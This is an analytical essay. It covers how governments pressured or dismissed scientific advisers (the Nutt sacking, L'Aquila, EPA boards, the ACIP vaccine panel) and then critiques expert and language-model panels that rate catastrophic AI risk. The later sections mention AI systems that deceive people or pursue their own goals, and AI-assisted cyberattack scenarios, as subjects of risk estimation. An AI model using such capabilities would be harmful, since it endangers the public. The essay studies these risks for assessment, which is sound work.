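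In *Home Secretary Sacks Chief Adviser*, a Times report reproduced by the Media Awareness Project, Nutt accepted that advice and policy are distinct but replied that they overlap, and that barring scientists from debate where they meet would devalue their contribution. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, publicly agreed with Nutt that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco, according to WSWS's *Britain* (2009). Beddington kept his job, which supports Johnson's claim that he had objected to Nutt's criticism of policy rather than his rating of the drugs. However, it is hard to publish a rating that contradicts the legal classes without criticising the policy that set them.

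Two council members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned that weekend. The council then told Johnson in a letter that a majority of its members had "serious concerns" (Media Awareness Project, *Johnson Under Fire As More Advisers Threaten to Resign*), and three more resigned after meeting him on 10 November. Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which produced the 2010 ranking with alcohol at the top. Days after the ranking appeared, a minister told the House of Lords that the government did not intend to review the classification system, because the criminal justice system needed stability (Hansard, 2010). The new committee could publish freely, but unlike the ACMD, it had no legal right to be consulted before ministers changed a drug's class.

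The dismissal led to new rules. UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009) mentions that Lord Rees, then president of the Royal Society, had proposed principles for the treatment of independent advice. The government's first draft of its own principles asked advisers and ministers to work towards a "shared position". Scientists objected, and the final version of March 2010 left this out. Under the final version, advisers should be free from political interference and may speak and publish, ministers should not prejudge their advice, and neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. A minister could use that last clause against an outspoken chair.

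The council's vet, Polly Taylor, resigned that same month because she had lost confidence in how ministers would treat its advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act required the council to include people from six named fields, including veterinary medicine, so critics questioned whether it could lawfully advise on a ban of the stimulant mephedrone after she left. Parliament removed the list of fields in 2011. This meant a single resignation could no longer stop the council's work, but it also gave ministers more freedom to choose its members.

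The council continued to give unwelcome advice, recommending against a ban on khat in 2013 and against tighter control of nitrous oxide in 2023. Ministers overruled it both times but did not dismiss the chair. But in 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council over political vetting, after a minister rejected a candidate who had criticised drug policy on social media. The main means of political influence had shifted from dismissal in 2009 to appointments in 2019. Members can object publicly when a colleague is dismissed, but they may never hear about the candidates a minister rejected.

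### L'Aquila and the meeting to reassure

In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy, and a laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting a large one from radon gas measurements. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, sent the national commission on major risks to meet in the city. In a phone call that investigators recorded, he told a regional official that the meeting would be a "media operation" to calm people.

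Six scientists and engineers met Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, for about an hour on 31 March. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a theory that seismologists reject. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule one out. The commission published no written assessment of its own before 6 April, when an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

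Boschi's statement was defensible, but it could mislead. Suppose a series of tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake in a given week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A scientist could then truthfully say either that a large earthquake was unlikely or that the danger had risen a hundredfold. Someone deciding whether to sleep in an old stone house needs to know both, but a meeting called to reassure people is more likely to produce the first statement.

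In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Prosecutors had charged them with assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance, although news reports around the world said that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The convictions concerned 29 of the victims, who according to the prosecution had stayed indoors because of the reassurance instead of going outside after a tremor, as local people usually did. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld the decision a year later.

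Bertolaso influenced the commission without dismissing anyone. He decided the purpose of the meeting in advance, and officials spoke to the public in the commission's place. A written statement that gave a probability would have made both harder. The trial then put a different pressure on advisers. If an adviser can go to prison for false reassurance but not for a false alarm, the safest course is to overrate every hazard. The commission's president resigned after the 2012 verdict, saying it was impossible to work in such conditions.

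### The EPA's science boards

Two committees advise the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on science: the Science Advisory Board and the smaller Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* traces their recent history. During President Trump's first term, EPA head Andrew Wheeler dismissed members of the clean-air committee and disbanded the panels that reviewed the science on air pollution. In 2021 his successor under President Biden, Michael Regan, replaced members of both committees to "reverse deficiencies". In January 2025 the agency dismissed the members of both again, to reverse "the politicization" it blamed on the Biden administration.

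Panels can be compared using the committee's advice on fine particles, which come from burning fuel and from wildfires and damage the heart and lungs. The annual limit was 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air when the panels began work.

| Panel | Advice on the annual limit |
|---|---|
| Wheeler's committee, 2019 | Most members: keep 12 |
| The particle panel that Wheeler had disbanded, meeting on its own, 2019 | 8 to 10 |
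| Regan's committee, 2022 | Majority: 8 to 10; minority: 10 to 11 |

Wheeler kept the limit at 12, and Regan lowered it to 9 in 2024. The first two panels reviewed much the same research in the same year, so new evidence cannot explain why they disagreed. Regan's committee agreed with one of them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several scientists sat on both panels. Regan's committee also had newer studies.

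Each administration claimed to be repairing the damage done by the last, but Regan had the stronger case. Wheeler's own committee told him in 2019 that it lacked some of the expertise it needed, and asked him to bring back the disbanded panel or appoint a similar one. Regan could cite this admission by his opponents' appointees. He still removed members before their terms ended, which made it easier for the next administration to do the same. The dispute also led to a legal precedent in 2020, when a federal appeals court let scientists challenge an EPA policy that barred holders of its grants from the panels, and ruled that judges could decide whether an advisory committee was fairly balanced.

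### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964, and most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, gave conflicts of interest as the reason. But CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* points out that his department's statement described no conflict involving a current member.

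The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so Kennedy could not have chosen a majority until 2028. The department also called these appointments an effort to "lock in public health ideology", according to BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee*.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. The table compares their main votes with the earlier policy.

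| Subject | Earlier policy | New panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative | In use | Stop using them (June 2025) |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Routine | Individual decision with a clinician (September 2025) |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative | Routine from birth | Individual decision by parents (December 2025, by 8 votes to 3) |

New evidence does not seem to explain the first of these votes. Stobbe (2025), in *Ousted vaccine panel members say rigorous science is being abandoned*, reports that the members heard an anti-vaccine advocate warn about thimerosal, but did not hear from the CDC staff whose analysis had found no link with disorders of brain development. Some members acknowledged that there was no proof of harm, but the panel still voted to remove thimerosal. Kennedy also excluded some medical organisations from the working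 groups that review evidence for the panel, calling the organisations special interest groups. Yet three of his appointees voted against the change to hepatitis B vaccination.

The government also made decisions without the panel. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP, even though Kennedy had by then chosen every member. The CDC made the change after hearing from the heads of three other health agencies.

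### The Boston ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, District Judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, suspended the new childhood schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the votes they had taken. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and the functions it performs, and Murphy concluded that the groups could probably show that the new panel was not.

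He began with the panel's charter, which requires members to know about immunisation or have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. He found that only six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". Two of the six were recent appointees whose qualifications he had assumed, so only four of the 13 he assessed met the standard. He also compared Kennedy's selection process with the usual one, which took about two years and included open calls for candidates and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy named his first group less than four months after taking office.

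These findings rested on thin evidence. The government relied on short biographies from the panel's website, and Murphy acknowledged that further evidence might show some members to be better qualified. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, the lawyer Aaron Siri, who defends the dismissals, complains that government lawyers never submitted the members' full CVs. tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* reports that Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, objected that a judge isn't qualified to assess vaccine experts. His objection has some force in his own case, because Murphy had to decide whether two recent papers on vaccines amounted to expertise. It has less force for six others, because the record contained no evidence that they had worked on vaccines.

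The panel's lack of balance was enough to decide the case, so the court did not rule on whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the panel. The court limited whom he could appoint, but it did not restore the 17 dismissed members or limit his power to dismiss.

Another legal question could weaken this protection. In a 2025 case about a different health panel, the Supreme Court wrote that the panel had stopped being an advisory committee when Congress gave it the power to issue binding recommendations. Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, asked both sides whether the same was true of ACIP, in which case the balance requirement would not apply. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the medical groups answered that ACIP's recommendations affect insurance only once the CDC's director adopts them. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks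 changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that the government had itself called the panel "purely advisory" when defending its decision to bypass it. On this reading, a panel could lose its protection against biased appointments once its recommendations became binding.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief judge of the appeals court said the order did not explain why blocking the appointments was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government's lawyer argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the panel because the court might block new members too. At the end of October the CDC asked for nominations. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a post on a blog that opposes the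 court's restrictions, reports that by mid-November the panel had cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next one for February 2027.

The lack of a working panel affects patients. The first mRNA flu vaccine received approval for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but insurers don't have to cover it without a recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old with asthma who paid $40 for it, and explains that if a recommendation came as late as January 2027, coverage might not become compulsory until 2029.

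### Committees that closed

An administration that closes an advisory panel avoids disputes over who should sit on it. Texas Public Radio's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* cites a count in *Nature* of more than 100 science-focused federal committees that the second Trump administration had terminated. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 closures at science agencies in 2025 alone. The two counts probably use different definitions. The White House called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not give reasons for individual closures.

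Some closures may have been sensible. NASA said that it had merged several committees into one, and a government that never closed a committee would accumulate many useless ones. But the government ended the committee on long Covid before its first meeting, so it could not have found the committee ineffective. Another closed panel advised hospitals on infections, including a drug-resistant fungus called *Candida auris*. Hilary Babcock, a former member, says that the CDC has interim guidance on the fungus but that updates have stopped. Closing a panel also leaves outsiders with no new ratings to compare with the old ones, as they would have if the government had replaced it.

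### The case for ministers

Voters can remove a minister but not an adviser, which is a strong reason for the minister to make the decisions whenever a rating contains value judgments. Johnson could not use science to determine how much weight to give to policing priorities, and Nutt's opinion on that deserved no special authority. The research on drug-company ties and committee votes suggests that conflicts of interest are also a real problem. And if one administration fills every seat on a panel, the next can fairly complain that it must take advice from people its opponents chose.

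The advisers reply that they want to state their findings and leave the decision to ministers. A minister who disagrees with a rating can publish it, reject it and explain why, as the government did with cannabis in 2008. Voters can then judge the minister's reasons. If the minister keeps replacing the panel until one gives the desired rating, the policy appears to voters to have scientific support, and nobody has to defend the departure from the earlier advice.

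A minister worried about conflicts of interest can name the members concerned and stop them voting on particular products. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members without identifying a conflict, which removed any unbiased members along with the biased ones. His complaint about appointments is harder to answer, because waiting until 2028 would have used up most of a presidential term. But he could have filled seats as they became vacant and published his objections to the existing members' advice in the meantime.

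### Pressure that leaves no record

Case histories cannot show how often panels change their ratings to avoid a fight. Suppose ministers in one country press 20 panels to change their ratings. Eighteen quietly comply, and the ministers dismiss the two that refuse. In another country, ministers press five panels and dismiss all five for refusing. A historian would find two scandals in the first country and five in the second, although political pressure changed 18 ratings in the first and none in the second.

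Les King described the ACMD before Nutt's time as "a rubber stamp, a poodle", according to Progressive Britain's *Tripping over Nutt* (2009). If he was right, the quiet decades before 2009 are not evidence that the council was independent. But King had just resigned in protest, so his account isn't neutral.

Surveys can detect some political pressure that dismissals don't reveal. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at US government agencies, and about 4,200 answered. Of those, 631 said someone had asked them to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work, and 703 said they had avoided the phrase or the subject without being told to. Self-censorship was thus at least as common as censorship among respondents. The 703 were 17% of respondents but only about 1% of everyone contacted, and the true rate is very uncertain because scientists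 with a grievance had more reason to answer.

A Canadian union for government scientists surveyed its members in 2013 and got a higher response rate, about a quarter. Ninety per cent of respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 24% said that someone had directly asked them to exclude or change information for non-scientific reasons. A new government later promised to let scientists speak, and when the union repeated the survey in 2017, the share who said they could not speak freely had fallen to 53%, still more than half. A change of government can thus make a large difference. Both surveys covered government employees, whose careers depend more on the government than those of outside panel members do.

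### Which protections held

| Protection | Where governments tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | US vaccine panel | Kennedy dismissed all 17 members at once |
| A legal duty to keep the panel balanced | US vaccine panel | A judge suspended 13 replacements nine months after the dismissals |
| Seats for named professions | British drugs council | Parliament abolished them in 2011 |
| Freedom to speak and publish | British drugs council, since 2010 | The council has opposed ministers openly, but they have vetted candidates |
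| Removal only with an outside board's approval | Voice of America | An appeals court enforced it after 15 months |

Fixed terms do little to protect advisers if the minister can end them without giving a reason. The four-year maximum for ACIP terms was a further weakness, because one administration could appoint every member within a single presidential term. With eight-year terms and staggered vacancies, a one-term president would normally appoint about half the members.

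Protection against removal has the best record in court, although the clearest example does not involve scientists. Under a 2021 law, nobody can remove the director of Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, without an advisory board's approval. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members, which left nobody who could approve a removal, and officials then tried to remove the director anyway. In November 2026 an appeals court ruled that they had broken the law, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*. The law still protected the director's post better than his ability to do the job, because officials had also put him on indefinite leave.

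Rules the executive writes for itself are the easiest to undo. When Kennedy began replacing the vaccine panel, federal regulations required each new or renewed committee to have a plan for balancing its membership. The government dropped this requirement in December 2025, while the lawsuit was under way. Murphy could still rely on the 1972 Act, which only Congress can change. In Britain, even a statute gives limited protection, because a government with a majority can usually amend it, as happened with the drugs council's reserved seats.

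Giving advisers the right to publish imposes little burden and helps even when ministers reject their advice. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who sat on the astrophysics committee that NASA closed, told Texas Public Radio that leaders had sometimes ignored the committee's expertise but that members thought it important "to get it down on record". A written record would have been particularly useful at L'Aquila, where residents heard an official's reassurance but not Boschi's caution.

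Ministers find it hardest to silence bodies outside government, but those bodies' ratings have no legal force. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy said the same day that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would not have the usual legal protection against vaccine injury claims. The 17 dismissed advisers suggested that professional organisations could coordinate their recommendations or an outside auditor could check ACIP's, but acknowledged that such bodies might lack access to the best data. Insurers could also choose which of these recommendations to cover.

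An outside rating can still influence policy after the government changes. The EPA ignored its disbanded panel on particle pollution in 2019, but the limit it adopted in 2024, 9 micrograms per cubic meter, was in the middle of the range the panel had recommended.

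## Expert panels that rate catastrophic risk from AI

Between September and November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks from AI. No minister appointed the panel or could dismiss it, so most doubts about its ratings concern accuracy rather than political pressure. Doubts about accuracy also apply to a newer kind of rating, in which experts or language models estimate each step of an AI-assisted attack.

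### Three rounds and 24 risks

Noetel and his co-authors published the study in June 2026. They took the risks from an MIT database, and these range from biased decisions to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Among those who named an employer, 12 worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. Many panellists are also co-authors of the paper.

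Panellists rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, an average of about eight each. Environmental harm was rated by 34 panellists and lack of transparency by 163. For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 10 points on the catastrophic level meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three Delphi rounds.

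In this study, a *catastrophe* kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy. Panellists rated each risk twice, first assuming that nobody adds new AI safeguards and then assuming that governments and companies adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. The table shows four of the risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm, through misuse or accident, from systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release unsafe systems.

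| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | 95% interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%. The 24 include harm to AI systems themselves, although the severity scale had no category for it and several panellists said they did not know how to rate it.

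The panel also judged that AI users and the public are most exposed to these risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments are most responsible for reducing them. Noetel points out that disagreement about exposure is mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it, but disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values.

### What the 21.5% measures

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the panel's average might have moved if a different group of similar experts had answered. It is not a range for the true risk. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's own answers and averaging each sample. Surveying four times as many experts would have roughly halved the interval's width, even if they all shared the same mistake.

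The interval also shows that the experts disagreed widely. With 120 raters, a width of 9.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among individual answers (9.5 ÷ 3.92 × √120). Because nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% means that many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. For example, the average and spread would be about the same if three quarters of the experts said 6% and a quarter said 68%. The median is therefore probably well below 21.5%, and anyone can calculate it from the team's published data.

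The answer form may also have raised the figures. A person who knew nothing about a risk and spread the 100 points evenly across the five severity levels would give catastrophe 20%, about what the panel gave dangerous capabilities. The experts' average severity for this risk was 3.49 out of 5, while an even spread would give 3, so they were not simply guessing. But people who divide points among headings tend to spread them out, and an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would have to assign it a tenth of a point. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half of a panel a form that splits the catastrophe level into several levels. If that half put more points on catastrophe in total, the form would be part of the explanation.

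The threshold is also much easier to reach in money than in lives. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, far below the £10 million per death implied by the top of level D in the British risk register. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts who tested the survey objected that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. After the change, a loss of $50 billion is too large for the "severe" level and too small for "catastrophic". Noetel accepts that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

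The ratings may also be skewed by who chose to answer. The team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of those people completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Suppose half of the 826 put a risk at 5% and half at 20%. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second replied, the average reply would be about 16%, although the average belief among all 826 was 12.5%. Noetel acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

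Because a different set of people rated each risk, even the order of the risks is uncertain. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the panellists chose their three greatest worries from the full list, but only 20th by severity. A fairer ranking would compare each pair of risks using only the people who rated both.

The researchers defend their choice of specialists by arguing that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% line as a convenient reference level. That description is fair, but the study's public web page goes further. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper cites American dam safety guidelines to support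 a similar claim. Those limits are a good reason to take a well-founded 10% estimate seriously, but no test has shown whether these experts' 10% is right.

Noetel also says the ratings agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose test, since any forecast from 1% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they concerned the deaths of about 800 million people. The different threshold must explain some of the gap, and asking one panel about both thresholds would show how much.

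The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, reviewed its design and employs two of its co-authors. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. A bank has no obvious reason to want a high or low figure for biological weapons, though a company that uses AI might welcome the finding that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility. Nothing in the paper suggests that the bank steered the result, and publishing its comments on the design would let outsiders check whether it did.

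### Eighteen risks at once

The 18 ratings can't be combined into one chance of disaster without knowing how the risks are linked. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If either all of them or none of them turned catastrophic, it would be 10%.

A world between these extremes might have a 20% chance of going badly, for instance because a technical breakthrough outpaces every safeguard. If each risk had a 46% chance of becoming catastrophic in that case and a 1% chance otherwise, its overall chance would still be 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%.

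Noetel warns against reading the ratings as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. The researchers did not ask the panel for a joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and competitive dynamics would probably cause harm mostly by making other risks on the list worse. The panel's implied chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore almost certainly lower than the 85%. It must be higher than the 10%, because the panel gave dangerous capabilities alone 21.5%.

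Also asking panellists for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would have avoided the problem. They could then have divided that chance among the 24 causes, although few claimed expertise in all of them.

### Splitting an attack into steps

One panellist objected that the survey did not make clear whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. Some of them might also have missed out under the alternative, an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover.

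Elicited risk models deal with this by first estimating the risk without AI. They are also meant to connect harm with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that measure what an AI system can do. A high score on a hacking benchmark doesn't show how many companies criminals will rob, so Touzet and colleagues treat such scores only as inputs to a risk estimate.

Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the damage done. They split each attack into steps, each with its own probability, and choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to estimate all of these numbers, assuming attackers have an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. An analyst can later use a new system's benchmark score to find the matching risk estimate.

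Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, criminals send tailored fake emails to a large company's staff, install malicious software and then steal data or money. The experts estimated the chance that the criminals could create and deploy the software. Professional forecasters had supplied a starting estimate of 25% without AI, which the experts were given. The benchmark tasks were security puzzles that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

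The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with AI systems of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a system that could solve the hardest puzzles.

This example shows how such a step affects the total. Suppose ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Half of the attempts get past the company's email defences, 25% of those lead to working malware, and 40% of those reach the money or data, causing an average loss of $1 million each. Only the 25% comes from the pilot, and the other numbers are invented.

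10 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $1 million = $10 million a year

Raising the malware step to 35% increases the expected loss to $14 million, and raising it to 65% increases it to $26 million. If AI also let each group make twice as many attempts, the $26 million would become $52 million. Errors multiply too, so experts who overestimated all six numbers by 30% would overestimate the total almost fivefold.

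Only seven experts answered every question in the pilot, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misunderstood what to estimate. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol but allowed 15 minutes per task, whereas Hemming and colleagues had given their reef experts two weeks for the first round alone. The experts worked in two separate groups, and across the five tasks the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. This difference was larger than the pilot's estimate of how much existing AI systems helped the criminals, which was 5 to 10 points.

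*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, including ransomware and attacks on infrastructure. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models, acting as experts, produced estimates at scale. A human reviewer then checked the language models' estimates for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

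The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could identify which step they dispute, which is impossible with a single overall rating such as 21.5%. Murray and colleagues note that when a scenario is split into narrow steps, experts may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined numbers describe no attack that could really happen. Estimating a whole stage at once avoids this problem but gives defenders less information about where to intervene.

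The same team tested one of its expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests that he did not simply approve what he was given. However, the test involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, and a risk model may need hundreds of estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace these panels. They gave a model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and ran a Delphi study in which the model also acted as facilitator. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

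Since nobody knows the true probability of most attacks, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on results that could be checked. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' results and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the estimates correlated with the real results at 0.87 to 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98 in a revised version of the paper). On one benchmark, the correlation fell to about zero or below when the researchers removed the names and descriptions, so the panels were using the information they received.

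Predicting test scores is much easier than rating a risk. The descriptions of the AI systems accounted for most of the improvement on that benchmark, and a panel could do well largely by recognising which systems were more advanced. That knowledge is little help in estimating how many criminals will use the systems or whether a hospital will notice an intrusion. The panels' stated ranges also contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, which suggests that many were too narrow.

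Lorenz and Fritz then asked their panels the malware pilot's questions. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, much less than the 16.6 points between the two human groups. Its estimates must therefore have differed from the other group's by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0). GPT-5.1 resembled one small group of experts, but the comparison does not show which group was right.

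Running the five roles on one model is closer to asking one expert five times than to asking five independent experts. In a repeat of the later cyber study, first estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while those from the same role played by the two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the roles had seen each other's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round answers and differences between models to judge uncertainty.

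A misunderstanding over ransoms illustrates the danger. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The panels had to estimate the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five roles on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Human panels can misread a question too, but here almost every member made the same mistake. The mistake was visible in the written reasoning, and the researchers could clarify the question and run the panels again without calling everyone back, as they would have had to do with a human panel. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

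The panels departed furthest from human experts on distant or extreme cases. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the second ice-sheet study, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 from the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Rating catastrophic AI risk also involves judging conditions far outside past experience, and Lorenz and Fritz did not test the panels on any catastrophe caused by AI. Relying on models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rate the danger of AI is also awkward, since both companies sell the systems being rated.

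### Which checks researchers have run

The table lists the checks that the researchers report for each rating.

| Rating | Questions with known answers | Second panel | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272-expert study | None reported | None reported | Forecast period ends in September 2030 |
| Malware pilot | None reported | Two small groups, 16.6 points apart | None reported |
| Nine cyber-risk models | One reviewer caught three planted errors | Language models, compared with human experts on one scenario | None reported |
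| Language-model panels | Benchmark results | Two models, also compared with human panels | None for actual attacks |

The organisers of the 2022 tournament went further than any of these researchers by scoring participants on short-term questions. Touzet and colleagues say that AI risk modelling still needs, among other things, calibrated expert judgment and proof that laboratory tests predict real harm.

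Seed questions would be the easiest check to add. Before rating the risk of cyberattacks, an expert could estimate how many hospitals will report a ransomware attack next quarter, or how much victims will pay in ransom.

As with the drug panels, a useful repeat of the Delphi study would need new organisers who recruit their own experts and write their own severity scale. The second panel could also include superforecasters, to show how much the ratings depend on asking specialists in AI risk.

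Outcomes will provide a limited test in 2030. If the averages are right and nobody adds safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes among the 18 risks is at least 1.8, however closely the risks are linked. But the chance of no catastrophe would be 15% or less if the risks were independent, and could approach 80% if they were tightly linked, so five years without a catastrophe would not refute the panel. If governments do add safeguards, the forecast for a world without them cannot be tested directly.

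Forecasts for the lower levels of the scale may be easier to check, because smaller harms happen more often. The panel also gave probabilities for "severe" harm, which covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion, and "substantial" harm, which starts at one death or $1 million. Researchers could count how many of the 24 risks reach each level by September 2030, if they decide beforehand how to tell which losses AI caused. They could test the cyber-risk models in a similar way sooner. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modelers should find the faulty step.

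## Who rates AI systems, and who can overrule or dismiss the raters

Unlike the 272 specialists who rated AI risks in 2025, the people who rate individual AI systems can sometimes delay a product, because developers have promised to add safeguards once a system's abilities cross a stated threshold. Most of these raters work for the company that wants to sell the system.

### How developers rate their own systems

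Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the *High* level in a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards. The company's top executives can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. British government departments had similar power over the outside reviewers of their risk scores.

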